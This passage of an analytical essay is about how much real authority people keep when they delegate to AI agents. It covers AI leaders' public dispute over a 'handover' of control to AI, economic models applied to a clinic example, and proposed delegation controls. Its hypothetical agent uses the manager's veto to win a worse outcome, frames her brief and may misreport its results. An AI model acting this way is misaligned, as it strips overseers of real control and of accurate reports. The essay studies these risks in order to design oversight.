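But everyone on those aircraft wanted to avoid a collision. When people agree on the goal, it is fairly easy to tell who makes better decisions. It is much harder when they disagree, because a decision that is better for idle doctors may be worse for untreated patients. The accuracy argument is therefore a strong reason to let AI do more execution and checking, but a weaker reason to let it choose the goals.

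### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of this question. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, keeping control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer.

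Mills relied on unnamed sources for the employees' views, but quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by name. Amodei had said in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions, which is close to the fourth view.

Executives at rival companies rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted technology to give everyone "greater agency and empowerment" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

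Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good.

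Amodei replied the day Mills's report appeared in Axios. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Axios stood by the report.

Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Altman had used the same phrase earlier that month about a gradual handover. Amodei's view of letting AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, was "mixed". He thought automating such tasks was often desirable, but that AI might need limits when it helps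 build the next AI systems.

He also attacked his rivals' motives, complaining that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control was a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

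*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, reasonably suggest support for a handover to AI.

So the company leaders all publicly opposed letting AI govern. They disagreed mostly about one another's sincerity and how much work to automate. But completing a task can involve setting policy. If the clinic's agent writes the whole reminder program, it may decide what counts as a missed appointment. If every clinic in the country then adopts the program, that definition will affect which patients get attention, even though nobody asked AI to govern. People could therefore keep all their official powers while making few of the important decisions.

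### Who signs and who knows

Economists have studied this gap inside companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to reject any proposal, but if only her employee knows which projects are good, she will usually approve what he suggests, because choosing at random could be much worse. The person with the information therefore often has real authority, even when someone else must approve the decision.

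In a simplified version of their model, the manager learns enough to choose for herself with probability $E$. Otherwise she approves the agent's proposal, if it has one, which happens with probability $e$. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the proposal is what she would have chosen if she had known enough. The clinic then does what she would have wanted with probability

$$E + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha$$

The agent has real authority when it makes a proposal that the manager doesn't understand, which happens in a share $(1-E)e$ of cases. Suppose the manager has ten hours a week for decisions and needs half an hour to understand each one. If the agent brings her 100 decisions a week, she understands 20 of them, so $E = 0.2$. With $e = 0.95$, the agent effectively makes 76 percent of the decisions, even though she signs them all. If it brings her 1,000, it effectively makes 93 percent.

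How much this matters depends on how well the agent's proposals match her wishes. With 1,000 decisions a week, the clinic does what she would have wanted about 90 percent of the time if $\alpha = 0.95$, and about 49 percent of the time if $\alpha = 0.5$. A well-aligned agent can therefore give her most of what she wants while she controls very little, and she might not notice if a new version served her less well.

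Her formal authority still has some value because she can investigate any decision. If she spends her ten hours on the 20 decisions that matter most, she may keep control of the clinic's direction. But to pick those 20, she has to know what the other 980 are about, and she will probably learn that from the agent's own list.

Aghion and Tirole also give managers a reason to hand over formal authority, which is that employees who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. An AI agent probably doesn't lose motivation like this, so the clinic has less to gain from giving up its right to decide.

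### What a veto is worth

A manager who fully understands a proposal can still have little influence if she can only accept or reject it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this with a model of votes on public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). Officials who want a large budget make a single proposal, and if voters reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level. When that level is very low, voters will approve much more spending than they want.

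For example, suppose the clinic double-books two slots a day, and the manager thinks five would be ideal. The agent's training rewards it for keeping doctors busy, so it aims for nine. She prefers whichever number is closer to five, and accepts a proposal if it is at least as good for her as the present two. She will therefore accept any number $x$ for which

$$|x-5| \le |2-5| = 3$$

So she accepts anything from two to eight. The agent proposes eight because that is the acceptable number closest to nine. Eight is as far from her ideal as two, so the agent has gained a lot and she has gained nothing, despite having a veto.

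She does better if she frames the problem first. If she limits the options to between four and six, the agent proposes six, which is only one away from her ideal. She can also do better by changing the proposal herself:

| What the manager can do | Result | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, with two as the fallback | 8 | 3 |
| Accept or reject, with one as the fallback | 9 | 4 |
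| Limit the options to between four and six first | 6 | 1 |
| Amend the proposal | 5 | 0 |

The second row shows how dependence on an agent can weaken a veto. If the clinic has lost the staff who used to manage double bookings, it might handle only one a day without the agent. The manager would then accept nine, the agent's full target. She could still refuse, but refusing would now do the clinic more harm.

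Asking for alternatives can also help if they come from agents with different aims. An agent that wanted only one double booking would compete with the first, and each could win her approval by proposing a number closer to five. Two copies of the first agent would both want nine, so neither would have a reason to propose fewer than eight.

All of this assumes that the agent's aims differ from the manager's. If it also wanted five, it would propose five and she would have no reason to use her veto. The model also assumes that the agent knows what she will accept. If it wasn't sure whether she would accept eight, it might propose seven to be safe. An agent that has learned her preferences from her past choices can serve her better, but if its aims differ from hers, it can also better predict what she will accept.

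In the model, a right to approve the result would give people surprisingly little protection if an agent's aims differed from theirs. The model doesn't establish whether agents are working against their users.

### When agents draft the brief and report the result

The limits of four to six protect the manager only if she sets them. Suppose the agent drafts the brief and suggests allowing between four and eight double bookings. If she approves that reasonable-sounding range without much thought, she is back to eight. The agent has then framed the problem, even though she officially did. She could prevent this by writing down the few limits she cares about most before she reads the draft.

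Agents also set subgoals that nobody approves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes between giving an agent a narrow task with strict instructions and letting it break up an objective and pursue its own subgoals, some of which it may delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent has a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions it carries out without questioning them. Small misunderstandings can then spread from agent to agent. If each handover preserves the manager's meaning 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, five handovers preserve it about 77 percent of the time.

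The agent usually summarises its own results at the end. In the double-booking example, neither a veto nor a limit of six would help if the agent reported nine double bookings as six. The misreporting needn't be deliberate, just as the relabelling of absences wasn't. The manager's approval gives her more control if some of her evidence comes from another source, such as the receptionist's own count of arrivals.

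### Authority, accountability and verifiable completion

Tomašev and colleagues propose several remedies for these problems. Before an agent starts, a specification should define its role, the resources it can use, how often it must report and how much autonomy it has. Tasks that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database, need stricter controls than drafting an email. An agent should also recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous, and question it or ask a person to confirm it.

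Explicit limits on authority are probably the easiest of these remedies to implement. The clinic can block the agent from opening medical records or double-booking more than six slots, and software can enforce both rules without anyone having to notice a violation. But in this framework, the delegator may itself be an AI agent. If that agent also drafts the specification, an AI agent would be setting the limits on other AI agents, and people would still need to set the outermost limits.

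The framework is also meant to keep responsibility from getting lost as tasks pass from one agent to another. It calls for auditable records so that people can tell who or what was responsible for a success or failure. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposal for managing teams of people and AI, goes further and gives every AI output a named human owner.

Naming someone as responsible makes it easier to know whom to ask, but doesn't ensure that this person could have prevented the mistake. Kozlovski discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. He argues that declaring the safety driver responsible wouldn't satisfy the tracing condition unless she had suitable training and the system let her act on her responsibility. If the clinic's manager can understand only 20 decisions a week, naming her as the owner of 1,000 mainly determines who gets the blame.

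The most ambitious remedy is "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can precisely verify the result. If a task is too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the delegator breaks it into smaller pieces until tests or proofs can check each one. This should make it much harder for an agent to get away with reporting six double bookings when there were nine.

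But the pieces can all pass their tests and still work badly together. Suppose one agent writes a booking program that accepts 115 patients for 100 slots, on the assumption that 15 percent won't come. Another writes reminders that cut absences to 6 percent. Each meets its specification, yet about 108 patients arrive for the 100 slots. Somebody has to check the whole result against what the clinic wanted.

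The clinic also can't turn every judgement into a test by dividing it up. It can count idle slots and untreated patients separately, but someone still has to decide how many idle slots are as bad as one untreated patient. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that highly subjective tasks usually need a person to specify what is valuable and give repeated feedback. Verifiable completion therefore helps the clinic enforce its framing of the problem, but can't replace that framing.

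These controls take time, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that simple, low-risk tasks may not justify them. That is sensible for most small tasks, but some small decisions, such as marking patients who don't reply as cancelled, have large effects. Bara adds that controls become harder to justify as AI gets better. After two years without a serious mistake, the clinic's managers may see the audits as a waste of money, even though they depend on the agent more than ever.

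*Intelligent AI Delegation* and *HAIF* are proposals, so it would be useful to test whether such controls keep people in charge. A company with 20 similar clinics could use the same agent in all of them and randomly assign each manager to aim for either fewer idle doctors or fewer missed diabetic check-ups. Each manager would frame the request and approve the result as usual. If the two groups' programs treated patients in much the same way, the managers' framing and approval would have made little difference to the goals the agent pursued.
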